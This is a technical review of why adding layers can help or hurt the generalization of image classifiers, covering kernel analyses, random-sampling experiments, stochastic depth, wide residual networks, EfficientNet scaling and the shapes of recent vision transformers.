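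They first calculated the kernel for infinitely wide convolutional networks with rectifiers. The training set was 250 planes and 250 trucks from CIFAR-10, which the method fits perfectly at any depth. As depth increased, test loss fell and then rose. The results don't depend on a random start, and the networks had no batch normalization or shrinking feature maps, so the U-shaped curve doesn't require any of these.

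Removing the rectifiers makes the kernel much simpler:

K(x, x′) = xᵀΘx′

Here each image is a list of pixel values, and Θ is a square table with one row and one column per pixel. The kernel multiplies pixel i of one image by pixel j of the other, weights the product by the entry in row i and column j of Θ, and adds up the results for all pairs of pixels.

Depth changes only Θ. For a single row of pixels and filters three pixels wide, each added layer replaces every entry with the sum of itself and its two neighbours along the same diagonal:

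new Θᵢⱼ = Θᵢ₋₁,ⱼ₋₁ + Θᵢⱼ + Θᵢ₊₁,ⱼ₊₁

Entries beyond the edge of the table count as zero. This corresponds to zero padding, in which the filter treats pixels outside the image as zeros. The new table also has a constant factor, which does not affect the predictions.

The starting table, Θ, depends on how the network ends. If the last layer has a separate weight for every position, Θ starts as the identity matrix, with ones on the main diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the network averages over all positions (pooling) before the last layer, every entry starts as 1.

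### Four pixels, worked out

Take an image with four pixels and start from the identity matrix. The off-diagonal entries stay at zero, and the main diagonal changes as follows:

(1, 1, 1, 1) → (2, 3, 3, 2) → (5, 8, 8, 5) → (13, 21, 21, 13)

For example, the 8 in the second step is 2 + 3 + 3, while the 5 at the end is only 3 + 2 because one neighbour is missing. The network weights the middle pixels more than the edge pixels but never links two different pixels.

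Now start from the table of ones. The main diagonal changes in the same way. The entries that link neighbouring pixels form a diagonal of length three, which becomes (2, 3, 2), then (5, 7, 5), then (12, 17, 12). Entries linking pixels two apart double at each step, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, and the entry linking the first pixel to the last stays at 1. After three layers, the table is:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
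|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pixel 1** | 13 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| **Pixel 2** | 12 | 21 | 17 | 8 |
| **Pixel 3** | 8 | 17 | 21 | 12 |
| **Pixel 4** | 1 | 8 | 12 | 13 |

All the links grow or stay constant, but the main diagonal grows fastest because shorter diagonals lose a larger share of their sums at the edges. In the long run, each layer multiplies a diagonal with q entries by 1 + 2cos(π/(q + 1)), which is 2.62 for the main diagonal and 2.41, 2 and 1 for the others. The links between pixels one, two and three apart therefore shrink, relative to the main diagonal, to about 0.92, 0.76 and 0.38 of their previous strength with each layer.

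The next table gives the largest entry for each distance, divided by the largest entry on the main diagonal.

| Distance between pixels | No layers | 1 layer | 3 layers | 10 layers | 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.06 | under 0.001 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.05 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

Suppose two images each have a single bright dot, at pixel 2 in one and pixel 3 in the other. With no filtering layers, the kernel depends only on the total brightness of each image, so it treats the two as identical. After 30 layers, their similarity is only 0.09, and the kernel treats a dot that has moved by one pixel as almost a new image. After three layers, their similarity is 0.81, and the kernel treats dots a short distance apart as similar but dots at opposite ends of the image as different.

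A middle depth can work best because it pools neighbouring pixels over a useful distance. A photograph's total brightness reveals little about what it shows, and comparing single pixels fails when an object moves slightly. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, Nichani and colleagues plotted the pattern of pixels that Θ weights most. The pattern covered much of the image in shallow networks, a smaller patch at middle depths and a single pixel in the deepest networks.

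The four-pixel example exaggerates the speed of the change. By the same formula, links between adjacent pixels in a row of 28 lose only about 0.03% of their relative strength per layer, and links between pixels 20 apart lose about 3.6%. After 100 layers, the distant links have shrunk to about 2% of their starting strength, while the adjacent ones have hardly changed. So in this model, a larger image needs more layers to reach the same pooling distance relative to its size.

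The change in Θ with depth also depends entirely on the edges of the image. If the filter wraps around to the opposite side instead of reading zeros past the edge, no terms are missing, and Θ stays the same at every depth apart from a constant factor. The kernels with rectifiers had a U-shaped test loss with either kind of padding, so the fading links in the linear model cannot be the only cause of the U shape.

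### Bias and variance in the linear model

When there are fewer training images than pixels, many weightings of the pixels fit the training images exactly, and Θ determines which one the kernel method chooses. To find the best Θ, Nichani and colleagues assumed that an image's true score is a weighted sum of its pixels, with weights β, and that each training label equals this score plus random noise. They used the fixed-design definitions, in which variance is the error that label noise adds and bias is the rest of the error.

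The first result concerns the covariance matrix Σ, which records how each pair of pixels varies together. With n images, p pixels and noise of variance σ², the variance is at least

σ² × n / (p − n − 1)

and it reaches this minimum only when Θ is proportional to Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix. With 10 images, 20 pixels and σ² = 0.01, the minimum is about 0.011. In a simulation with these numbers, Nichani and colleagues chose the covariance so that Σ⁻¹ matched Θ for 50 layers. Variance fell as layers were added up to 50, then rose.

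The second result is that mixing some of the matrix ββᵀ into Θ never increases the bias. The entry of ββᵀ for pixels i and j is βᵢβⱼ, so a kernel built from this matrix alone compares images only by their true scores. Bias is therefore low when Θ is well aligned with the true weights. If the right answer depends on averages over small patches, the depth whose Θ pools over patches of that size should have low bias.

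The two aims can conflict. If two neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9, the off-diagonal entries of their inverse covariance matrix are −0.9 times the diagonal entries. Θ contains only sums of non-negative numbers, so it cannot match these negative entries, but adding layers at least shrinks its positive off-diagonal entries towards zero. In this model, the best depth for limiting error from noisy labels on smooth photographs is therefore probably greater than the best depth for reducing bias.

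The researchers tested the bias result on handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST. They treated 50 of each as the whole population and found a β that gave every image its correct label. They then trained on 10 of these images at a time and measured the loss on all 100, averaged over 20 random draws. As depth increased, the loss fell and then rose, and it was lowest near the depth where Θ was best aligned with β. The labels contained no noise, so the test did not measure variance.

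Unlike a real classifier, a linear network with infinitely wide layers can only add up weighted pixels, and it cannot learn new features because its weights hardly move during training. The calculation shows one way a middle depth can be best, but Nichani and colleagues have not shown that the same mechanism operates in residual networks.

### Labels that depend on a few inputs or on all of them

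The best depth also depends on what determines the label. Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Is deeper better?*, trained fully connected networks on lists of random numbers with two kinds of labels. In the "2-local" task, the label depends on the sign of the product of two particular entries. In the "2-global" task, it depends on the sign of a sum of many such products, spread over the whole list.

They trained networks with up to ten hidden layers of 500 units on 10,000 examples until the networks made no mistakes on the training set. Test error fell with depth on the local task and rose with depth on the global one. The number of weights did not explain the local result, since a network with seven hidden layers and about 100,000 weights did better than one with a single hidden layer and about a million.

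A single hidden layer of 10 to 100 units can represent the local rule almost perfectly, so the deeper networks' advantage must have come from something other than the ability to represent it. Mori and Ueda suggest that it comes from how layers amplify small differences between inputs. Slightly changing one of the two important entries can flip a local label, so the network has to give very different outputs for very similar inputs. With 100 entries, a global label depends on a sum whose typical size is about 10, and changing one entry by 0.5 alters only two of its terms, so the label is less likely to flip. A deep network's sensitivity therefore helps with local labels and hurts with global ones.

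They tested this explanation on networks trained on random labels, which left no rule to learn. They changed one entry of each test input at a time and counted how often the predicted label stayed the same. The label changed more often with seven hidden layers than with one. Depth therefore makes networks more sensitive to single entries whatever the task, which is an inductive bias in the sense used here.

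In these experiments, a "local" label depends on only a few input entries, which need not be close together. Mori and Ueda expect local features to matter in typical image classification, but a photograph's label usually depends on both small details and the overall arrangement. A middle depth might well work best for a task that combines the two. However, their experiments tested each kind of label separately, and fully connected networks on random numbers are a poor model of convolutional networks on photographs.

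Mori and Ueda (2022) followed up in *Interplay between depth of neural networks and locality of target functions*. They compared networks with the same number of weights at every depth and found the same contrast, even when they added noise to the training labels. When the labels came from a simple weighted sum, however, a single hidden layer did best, whether the sum involved one entry or all of them.

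Their results also cast doubt on using kernels to explain the effect of depth. When the target was the product of two entries, test error fell with depth in real networks but rose with depth in the neural tangent kernel. The kernel matched the networks when the training steps were very small, but the networks generalized best with larger steps, which let the weights move far enough to learn useful features. This does not directly refute the analysis by Nichani and colleagues, who used a convolutional kernel, but it shows that a kernel can wrongly predict whether more layers help.

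### Separating the architecture from the training method

Adding layers might hurt generalization because most deep networks that fit the training data generalize worse, or because training picks one that does. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, tried to separate these causes by drawing weights at random, without any training, and keeping only the networks that classified every training image correctly, until they had 100. Comparing these with trained networks shows the effect of the training method.

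Random sampling quickly becomes impractical as the number of training images grows. A classifier that guesses between two classes gets all 16 images right about once in 65,000 attempts, and all 32 right about once in four billion. Peleg and Hein therefore used at most 32 training images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10, always from two classes, such as birds and ships. They tested a small convolutional network, a fully connected network and a small residual network.

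An earlier study by Chiang and colleagues used the same method and concluded that training adds little. Peleg and Hein traced this to the starting weights. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, trained networks averaged 83.6% test accuracy at telling zeros from sevens after 16 training images, and randomly sampled networks averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3% and the sampled ones did not improve.

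Wider trained networks were more accurate, while the accuracy of sampled networks stayed about the same, so the benefit of width came from training. Deeper sampled networks were consistently less accurate. Training offset this loss on the easy task of telling zeros from sevens, where accuracy stayed about the same, but on threes and fives deeper trained networks also got worse. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm from depth to the architecture because it appeared with and without training.

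They also found that a randomly drawn deep network was less likely than a shallow one to fit the training images, which they take as a sign that deep networks tend to compute more complex functions. Another possible reason is that random deep networks more often give every image the same label, and a network that does this can't fit a training set with two classes.

The experiment does not fully isolate depth, because Peleg and Hein made each network shallower by removing its largest remaining layer, which also changed the number of weights and the mix of layer types. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and they expect deeper networks to do well with enough data. With 25,000 training images, the networks of Yang and colleagues usually improved as depth increased from 18 to 50 layers.

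Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a limit on how much harm extra layers can do to a randomly sampled network. They assume that a small network, with width w and depth d, already explains the data. A larger network with width W and depth D can reproduce the small one with a vast number of different weight settings. These make up most of the settings that fit the training data, so a random choice among them usually generalizes well. The chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most about

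w × d × W × D / n

ignoring logarithms, where n is the number of training examples. Doubling the depth of the large network doubles this bound, while it roughly quadruples the VC bound. The theorem is an upper limit, so it allows the harm that Peleg and Hein saw without showing that it must happen. With only a few dozen images, the limit is too weak to rule out large errors.

If m of the training labels are wrong, the bound becomes roughly W × (w × D + m) × d / n. The part that comes from the wrong labels, W × m × d / n, grows with the width W but not with the depth D, except through logarithms.

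### When extra layers improve random networks

In a simpler model, depth has the opposite effect. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, where the task is to recover an unknown matrix from a few measurements of it. The model's guess is the product of d weight matrices, usually with no rectifiers between them. Like Peleg and Hein, Alexander and colleagues drew the weights at random until the guess fitted the measurements.

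They proved that the chance of a bad guess shrinks in proportion to 1/d as layers are added, so very deep models recover the matrix almost perfectly. But they also proved that as the layers widen, a guess that fits the measurements becomes no better than one drawn without using the measurements.

Depth helps because a product of many random matrices comes close to having rank one. Each multiplication stretches some directions more than others, and the differences build up. If the strongest direction gained a factor of 1.5 over the next at every layer, it would be about 58 times as strong after ten layers. Garrod and colleagues found a related preference for low-rank solutions in trained networks.

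The theorem assumes that the unknown matrix has rank one, which is also the rank the deep model tends toward. In the experiments, the matrix had 25 entries and the model received 15 measurements. These are too few to determine 25 independent numbers, but a rank-one matrix of this size has only nine. A deep model that tends strongly toward rank one can therefore find the right matrix, while a shallow one can end up with one of the many wrong matrices that also fit the measurements. If the unknown matrix had full rank, the same tendency would probably make the deep model less accurate.

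The proof also assumes a particular kind of measurement, no rectifiers, and weights scaled so that the product keeps a constant size. Alexander and colleagues saw the same trend in experiments with two nonlinear functions between the layers, at depths up to ten. Ordinary gradient descent did well at every depth in these experiments, so extra layers mattered mainly when the weights came from random sampling.

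Alexander and colleagues suggest that confounding factors may explain why Peleg and Hein found the opposite. One may be the small training sets, since Peleg and Hein limit their conclusion to sets of that size. The tasks also differ. Telling birds from ships does not obviously have a rank-one solution, so the tendency that helps a deep model recover a simple matrix may not help it classify photographs.

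## How data, regularization and width change the best depth

The best depth for an image classifier depends on the number of training images, how the network is trained and how wide its layers are. Changing any of these can change whether a shallow or a deep network performs better.

### The size of the training set

In *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, Zhouluo (2026) trained residual networks of five depths on 5,000 to 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Every network trained for 100 epochs without data augmentation, weight decay or dropout, so little besides the training images limited overfitting. The table shows accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images.

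| Training images | 18 layers | 34 layers | 50 layers | 101 layers | 152 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 63.96% | 62.89% | 60.94% | 61.90% | 59.07% |
| 10,000 | 73.84% | 72.70% | 71.07% | 72.02% | 71.08% |
| 20,000 | 79.46% | 80.59% | 79.24% | 80.01% | 79.06% |
| 30,000 | 82.43% | 83.09% | 82.52% | 82.67% | 83.49% |
| 50,000 | 85.60% | 86.81% | 87.09% | 85.96% | 86.35% |

With 5,000 or 10,000 images, the 18-layer network did best. With 20,000 or more, at least one deeper network beat it. The 152-layer network was 4.9 points behind the 18-layer one with 5,000 images and 0.75 points ahead with 50,000.

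On CIFAR-100, the 18-layer network beat every deeper one at every training set size. With 5,000 images, or 50 per class, it reached 28.10% accuracy and the 152-layer network reached 16.89%. With the full 50,000 images, the gap narrowed from 11 points to 2 (60.03% against 57.91%). The 18-layer network also did best on a 5,000-image sample of CIFAR-10, which has 500 images per class, the same as the full CIFAR-100 training set. The number of images per class may therefore matter as well as the total.

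Each network was trained from a single random start, so small differences mean little. Zhouluo lists the 18-layer network again in a separate comparison of colour and grey pictures, trained on the same 50,000 colour images from CIFAR-10. There it reached 86.77% instead of 85.60%, which would put it ahead of the 152-layer network. Chance probably also explains why the best depth goes from 34 layers at 20,000 images to 152 at 30,000 and back to 50 at 50,000. The gaps of 5 and 11 points with 5,000 images are too large to dismiss as chance.

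The experiment has other weaknesses. Zhouluo had no validation set and reported each network's accuracy at the epoch that did best on the test images, which inflates the results of networks whose accuracy fluctuates. The networks with 18 and 34 layers have two-layer blocks, while the deeper ones have three-layer bottleneck blocks, so depth is not the only difference. Training for 100 epochs gives about 39,000 updates with 50,000 images but only about 4,000 with 5,000 images, so the deepest networks may have done badly on small training sets partly because they needed more updates. Training errors would help to separate this explanation from overfitting, but Zhouluo's accuracy tables do not list them.

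### The 1,202-layer network

Extra layers can hurt even with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Kaiming He and colleagues trained residual networks on this dataset with mild augmentation. Test error fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.97% at 56 and 6.43% in the best of five runs at 110, but was 7.93% at 1,202. That is about eight standard deviations above the average of the five 110-layer runs, so the gap is unlikely to be chance.

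He and colleagues thought their 1,202-layer ResNet had a higher test error on CIFAR-10 than their 110-layer one because it overfit. Its training error was below 0.1%, which rules out degradation. It had 19.4 million weights, against 1.7 million at 110 layers, and they thought this might be too many for such a small dataset. They had deliberately left out strong regularization such as dropout, which the best CIFAR-10 results at the time used, and suggested that adding it might help.

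### Skipping blocks at random

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, tried a new kind of regularization on the same architecture. It trains a shorter network on each batch of images but uses the full network for testing:

1. For each batch, the computer decides at random whether to keep or skip each residual block. The input of a skipped block passes along the shortcut unchanged, and the block's weights receive no gradient.
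2. Each block has a survival probability, which is its chance of being active. The probability falls in a straight line from 1 at the input to 0.5 at the last block, because later blocks rely on the features that early blocks extract. In a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, the 27th block has a survival probability of 0.75, and about 40 blocks are active on average.
3. At test time all the blocks are active, and the network multiplies the output of each one by its survival probability.

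The last step keeps the signal at the average size that later layers received during training. If a block with a survival probability of 0.75 adds 0.8 to a value whenever it is active, it adds 0.6 on average during training. At test time the block is always active, so the network scales its contribution to 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Huang and colleagues compared ordinary training with stochastic depth on CIFAR-10:

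| Test error | 110 layers | 1,202 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.41% | 6.67% |
| Stochastic depth | 5.25% | 4.91% |

With ordinary training, the 1,202-layer network's error was again higher than the 110-layer network's, but the gap was only 0.26 points, smaller than He and colleagues had found. Huang and colleagues trained the deeper network for longer and used the version with the lowest error on 5,000 held-out images. With stochastic depth, the deeper network's error was 0.34 points lower than the shallower one's. Chance could account for some of these small differences, but it cannot plausibly explain why stochastic depth cut the deeper network's error from 6.67% to 4.91%.

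At test time, the 1,202-layer network has the same layers and the same number of weights however it was trained, so its capacity alone did not make it overfit. The depth at which extra layers start to hurt therefore depends partly on the training procedure.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. First, gradients pass through fewer blocks in a shortened network, and the researchers measured larger gradients in the early layers. Second, random skipping trains a vast number of shorter networks that share their weights, and the full network behaves roughly like an average of them. The averaging is the more likely reason at 1,202 layers, because He and colleagues had already fitted the training images almost perfectly with a network of this depth, which left little for easier optimization to improve.

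The best amount of layer skipping in stochastic depth depends on how deep the network is. With 110 layers, any final survival probability from 0.4 to 0.8 worked well. Shallower networks did better with less skipping, and stochastic depth clearly beat ordinary training only when the network was deep enough.

Stochastic depth does not replace other regularization. Without data augmentation, it lowered the 110-layer network's error on CIFAR-10 from 13.63% to 11.66%, but the same network reached 6.41% with augmentation and no stochastic depth.

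The benefit of stochastic depth was much smaller on larger training sets. On SVHN, with about 600,000 training images of house numbers, it reduced the error of a 152-layer network only from 1.80% to 1.75%. On ImageNet, it made a 152-layer network slightly worse. The error was 23.38% with stochastic depth and 23.06% without it after 90 epochs, and 21.98% and 21.78% after 120. Its only advantage there was speed, since 120 epochs with it took almost as long as 90 without.

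Huang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may require a more complex model than a 152-layer network. A network that is not overfitting gains little from regularization, and skipping blocks reduces its capacity at each update. The ImageNet result therefore suggests that overfitting was not the main limit on 152-layer networks under that training recipe.

### Shrinking gains on ImageNet

He and colleagues measured shrinking gains from added layers on ImageNet. Their comparison is cleaner than Zhouluo's because their networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers use the same kind of block. They tested each network in two ways, averaging its predictions over ten crops of each image or over several image sizes.

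| Layers | Multiply-add operations per image | Top-1 error, ten crops | Top-1 error, several sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.8 billion | 22.85% | 20.74% |
| 101 | 7.6 billion | 21.75% | 19.87% |
| 152 | 11.3 billion | 21.43% | 19.38% |

Going from 50 to 101 layers cut the ten-crop test error by 1.10 percentage points. Going from 101 to 152 layers added the same amount of computation but cut the error by only 0.32 points, or about 160 of the 50,000 validation images. In tests at several image sizes, the gain shrank less, from 0.87 points to 0.49.

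A better training recipe can raise accuracy more than these extra layers do. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) started with a 200-layer residual network that reached 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Changes to training alone raised this to 82.2%, more than twice the 1.4-point gain from 50 to 152 layers in the ten-crop test.

Their results also show that residual networks can overfit ImageNet. Extending training from 90 to 350 epochs lowered the 200-layer network's accuracy from 79.3% to 78.8%. Longer training helped only with more regularization. Bello and colleagues added stochastic depth, random distortions of the training images and label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than completely confident in the correct label. Stochastic depth contributed 0.2 points. Adding dropout then lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, but reducing the weight decay raised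 it by 1.5 points. Too much regularization can therefore keep a large network from performing as well as it could.

A separate comparison covered networks with 50 and 200 layers, each trained with and without the extra regularization. The deeper network was 2.8 points more accurate in both cases, at 82.5% against 79.7% without the regularization and 85.5% against 82.7% with it. The 200-layer network also used larger images, so depth explains only part of this gap.

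### Wide networks with fewer layers

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, asked whether widening residual networks is better than deepening them. They multiplied the number of filters in every block by a factor k. The number of weights grows linearly with depth but quadratically with k, so doubling the width adds as many weights as quadrupling the depth.

The table shows their test errors on CIFAR-10 for two of the widest settings. They did not list every combination.

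| Layers | k = 8 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.81% | 4.56% |
| 22 | 4.38% | 4.44% |
| 28 | – | 4.17% |
| 40 | 4.66% | – |

With a widening factor of k = 8, error fell from 16 to 22 layers but was higher again at 40. At k = 10, it was still falling at 28 layers. Zagoruyko and Komodakis concluded that both depth and width help until the network has so many weights that it needs stronger regularization. Dropout seems to have raised that limit. With dropout and k = 10, a 40-layer network had a CIFAR-10 error of 3.8% in a single run, while a 28-layer network had a median error of 3.89% over five runs. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 18.3% and 18.85%, respectively.

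Wide networks also did better than very deep, thin ones with a similar number of weights. On CIFAR-10, a thin 1,001-layer network with 10.2 million weights had an error of 4.92%, while a 40-layer network with k = 4 and 8.9 million weights had an error of 4.53%. The 40-layer network also trained eight times faster, because graphics cards can compute a layer's filters in parallel but have to compute successive layers in order.

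These results weaken the idea that the 1,202-layer network, with 19.4 million weights, simply had too many. A 28-layer network with k = 10 has 36.5 million weights, and its error was 4.00%, so 19.4 million weights are not too many for CIFAR-10 in general. But Zagoruyko and Komodakis also used five times as much weight decay as He and colleagues, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in error comes from depth.

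On ImageNet, depth was harder to replace with width. An 18-layer network three times the usual width had an error of 24.06% with 101.8 million weights. A 34-layer network twice the usual width had an error of 23.39% with 86 million weights. An ordinary 50-layer network with bottleneck blocks had about the same error as the wide 18-layer one, 24.01%, with only 25.6 million weights.

Widening a 50-layer network worked about as well as adding layers. Zagoruyko and Komodakis doubled the width of the middle layer in each of its bottleneck blocks, which brought its error to 21.9%, slightly below the 22.16% of a 152-layer network. The wider network had 14% more weights than the 152-layer one but ran about a fifth faster. A 200-layer network had a slightly lower error, 21.66%, but was much slower.

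### Scaling depth, width and image size together

The best depth, width and image size also depend on each other. In a larger image, an object covers more pixels, so a network needs more layers before one unit can receive input from the whole object. The network may also need more filters to capture the finer detail. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) therefore increases all three in fixed proportions.

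The EfficientNet scaling rule multiplies depth by 1.2, width by 1.1 and image side length by 1.15 at each step. Doubling the depth doubles the computation, but doubling the width or the side length quadruples it, so one step multiplies the computation by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15², or about 1.9. After three steps, the network is 1.7 times as deep and 1.3 times as wide, its images are 1.5 times as long on each side, and it needs about seven times as much computation.

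Tan and Le tested the idea on a 50-layer residual network with roughly four times its original computation.

| Change to the 50-layer network | Multiply-adds per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 billion | 76.0% |
| Four times the depth | 16.2 billion | 78.1% |
| Twice the width | 14.7 billion | 77.7% |
| Twice the image size | 16.4 billion | 77.5% |
| All three, in smaller amounts | 16.7 billion | 78.8% |

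Scaling depth, width and image size together gained 0.7 percentage points of accuracy over scaling depth alone. The gain was larger for the study's own small baseline network, which reached 81.1% with joint scaling and 79.0% with depth alone. A network that has stopped improving with depth may therefore improve again if it is also made wider or given larger images.

Tan and Le searched for the three proportions on the small baseline network and applied them unchanged to much larger ones, because searching at full size would have taken too much computation. They also increased dropout from 20% in the smallest network to 50% in the largest, so their results do not show how the deeper networks would have performed if dropout had been held fixed.

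### Deeper or wider when a network overfits

Bello and colleagues doubted that proportions found on small networks, or after short training, would suit large ones. They trained residual networks with 101 to 400 layers on ImageNet, and others up to twice the usual width. They repeated this at four image sizes and for 10, 100 and 350 epochs, and judged the networks by accuracy for a given running time.

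Widening worked best with 10 epochs of training. At 100 epochs, the better choice depended on image size. At 350 epochs, deepening beat widening by a large margin at every image size, and widening sometimes lowered accuracy even with more regularization. Bello and colleagues therefore recommend adding depth where overfitting can occur and width otherwise. Widening also did little for the residual networks in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021), which are scaled up only in depth and image size.

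Bello and colleagues suggest that widening a network causes more overfitting than deepening it because widening adds more weights. Going from 50 to 152 layers triples the computation and multiplies the number of weights by 2.4. Widening every layer enough to triple the computation also roughly triples the weights. The difference is larger if the new layers go into the early stages, where blocks have fewer weights.

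This advice is mostly compatible with the U-shaped curve that Nichani and colleagues found in networks that interpolate, because the two groups studied networks in different conditions. The findings seem to conflict because, in Nichani and colleagues' experiments, adding layers eventually raised test loss, while widening lowered it.

Nichani and colleagues' networks fitted 25,000 small CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly. Bello and colleagues trained on more than a million ImageNet images, distorted them heavily and strengthened the regularization as the networks grew, which makes a perfect fit much less likely. A network can still overfit long before it fits its training data perfectly, because its test error can start to rise while its training error is well above zero.

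Yang and colleagues found that variance rises and then falls as width grows, which may explain why width had opposite effects. The wide ImageNet networks may still have been in the range where variance rises and more filters make overfitting worse, and the CIFAR-10 networks in the range where variance falls. This is a guess, because neither Bello and colleagues nor Nichani and colleagues measured variance in these networks.

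Nichani and colleagues put most of their added layers into the third stage and let computation grow with depth, while Bello and colleagues asked how best to use a given amount of running time.

The advice of Bello and colleagues therefore applies best to long training on a large dataset that the network does not fit perfectly. For a network that already fits its training images, the results of Nichani and colleagues are a better guide, and they suggest adding width. The CIFAR-10 results of Zagoruyko and Komodakis are consistent with this, since their wide networks did better with more width and could do worse with 40 layers.

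For a new task, Bello and colleagues recommend training a few networks of different shapes for the full number of epochs. In their experiments, the shape that performed best after 10 epochs was not the best after 350.

### The best depth for a fixed computing budget

Even with unlimited images, extra layers can raise the error if the amount of computation is fixed. A deeper network needs more computation per image, so it sees fewer images before the budget runs out. Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Getting ViT in Shape*, described this for vision transformers with the formula

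error ≈ αx⁻ᵃ + (βxᵇ + ξ)t⁻ᶜ + ε

where x is the depth, t is the total training computation, and the other symbols are positive constants that they estimated from experiments. The first term falls as layers are added, because a deeper network can represent more. The second term rises with depth and falls with computation, and reflects how far training still has to go. The last term, ε, is the error that would remain with unlimited depth and computation.

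In a simple example with invented numbers that leaves out ξ and ε, the error is 40/x + 0.1x/s, where s stands for the effect of the computing budget.

| Error, in % | 10 layers | 20 layers | 40 layers | 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget (s = 1) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| Larger budget (s = 4) | 4.25 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Each row is a U-shaped curve. It rises at the right because the deeper networks have not trained for long enough, not because of overfitting. The larger training budget moves the best depth from 20 layers to 40.

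In the general formula, the best depth is proportional to t raised to the power c/(a + b). Alabdulmohsin and colleagues estimated this power for three dimensions of a vision transformer: about 0.45 for the number of blocks, 0.22 for the width of the tokens and 0.6 for the size of the small network inside each block. With ten times as much computation, the best number of blocks would grow by a factor of 2.8, the best token width by 1.7 and the best size of the small network by 4.0, taking each dimension alone.

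To estimate these powers, they started from a large shape and changed one dimension at a time. For depth, they trained networks with 8 to 24 blocks, keeping the width and the small networks large enough not to limit accuracy. They trained on JFT-3B, a private Google collection of about 3 billion labelled images, and ran 115 experiments in total.

They then used the estimates to design a model called SoViT-400m. After fine-tuning, it reached 90.3% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as a vision transformer 2.5 times its size trained with the same amount of computation. This result tests depth, width and the small networks together, so it supports the overall shape rather than the estimate for depth alone.

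The formula assumes an unlimited supply of new images, so it cannot predict the best depth for a small dataset. It does suggest a reason why wider networks did better than deeper ones in the 10-epoch experiments of Bello and colleagues. Very deep networks may not have trained long enough to use their layers.

### The shapes of current image models

The largest recent image models have grown mostly in width. Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) has 6.7 billion weights, about six times as many as its predecessor, DINOv2, but both have 40 blocks. The number of values per token grew from 1,536 to 4,096. The three largest versions of Apple's AIMv2 all have 24 blocks, according to *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026).

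| Model | Blocks | Values per token | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 12 | 384 | 22 million |
| DINOv3-B | 12 | 768 | 86 million |
| DINOv3-L | 24 | 1,024 | 307 million |
| AIMv2-H | 24 | 1,536 | 632 million |
| AIMv2-1B | 24 | 2,048 | 1.2 billion |
| AIMv2-3B | 24 | 3,072 | 2.7 billion |
| DINOv3-7B | 40 | 4,096 | 6.7 billion |

A transformer block has about four weight layers in sequence, two in the attention step and two in the feed-forward network. Forty blocks therefore have about 160 layers, close to the 152 in the residual network that won the 2015 ImageNet competition. Over the following decade, the number of weights grew about a hundredfold.

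The training sets grew even faster. DINOv3 trained without labels, mainly on 1.7 billion images that its developers selected from about 17 billion Instagram pictures. Google's *SigLIP 2* (2025) learned from 10 billion images paired with 12 billion pieces of text. DINOv3-7B has about four weights per training image, while the 1,202-layer network had nearly 400. Such models are far less able to memorize individual pictures, so the overfitting seen on CIFAR is weak evidence about their best depth.

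DINOv3's depth and width do not follow the estimates of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, in which the best depth grows faster than the best width as computation increases. This does not show that either is wrong, because the estimates come from training with labels and their largest network had 40 blocks. Width is also easier to compute in parallel than depth, which gives developers a practical reason to prefer it.

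A network trained on ImageNet alone can still be very accurate. The largest model in *ViT-5* (2026), a vision transformer trained from scratch on ImageNet, reaches 86.0% accuracy on 384×384 images, ahead of the best earlier convolutional network at 85.5%. SoViT-400m is 4.3 points more accurate than the ViT-5 model, but its pretraining used billions of images.

The shapes of released models do not show which depth is best, because their developers changed several things at once. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test by comparing image encoders of different depths and widths inside a model that also handles text, with the same total training computation for each. A wider encoder with more weights than the default answered questions about images only about as well. The half-depth encoder, with 14 layers, also had fewer weights than the default, so that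 comparison does not separate the effect of depth from the effect of size. Neither result concerns classification.

The way a network reaches its final depth also matters. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers on ImageNet without labels, starting with 4 blocks and adding 4 at a time until they had 24 or 32. Each new group started as a copy of existing blocks and then trained separately. In one schedule for a 24-block network, the training time at each depth was proportional to the depth, from 1/21 of the total at 4 blocks to 6/21 at 24.

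The experiments compared each growing network with one that had its full depth from the start and trained on the same number of images. Feature quality was measured by training a simple classifier on the frozen network's output. For a 24-block network that learned by filling in hidden parts of images, growing raised ImageNet accuracy from 60.28% to 63.64% and used about 20% less computation. For a network trained with the DINOv3 method, the gain was much smaller, from 83.40% to 83.73%, with 14% less computation. The results also depended on which blocks were copied, and one method of choosing them made the first network slightly worse than ordinary training.

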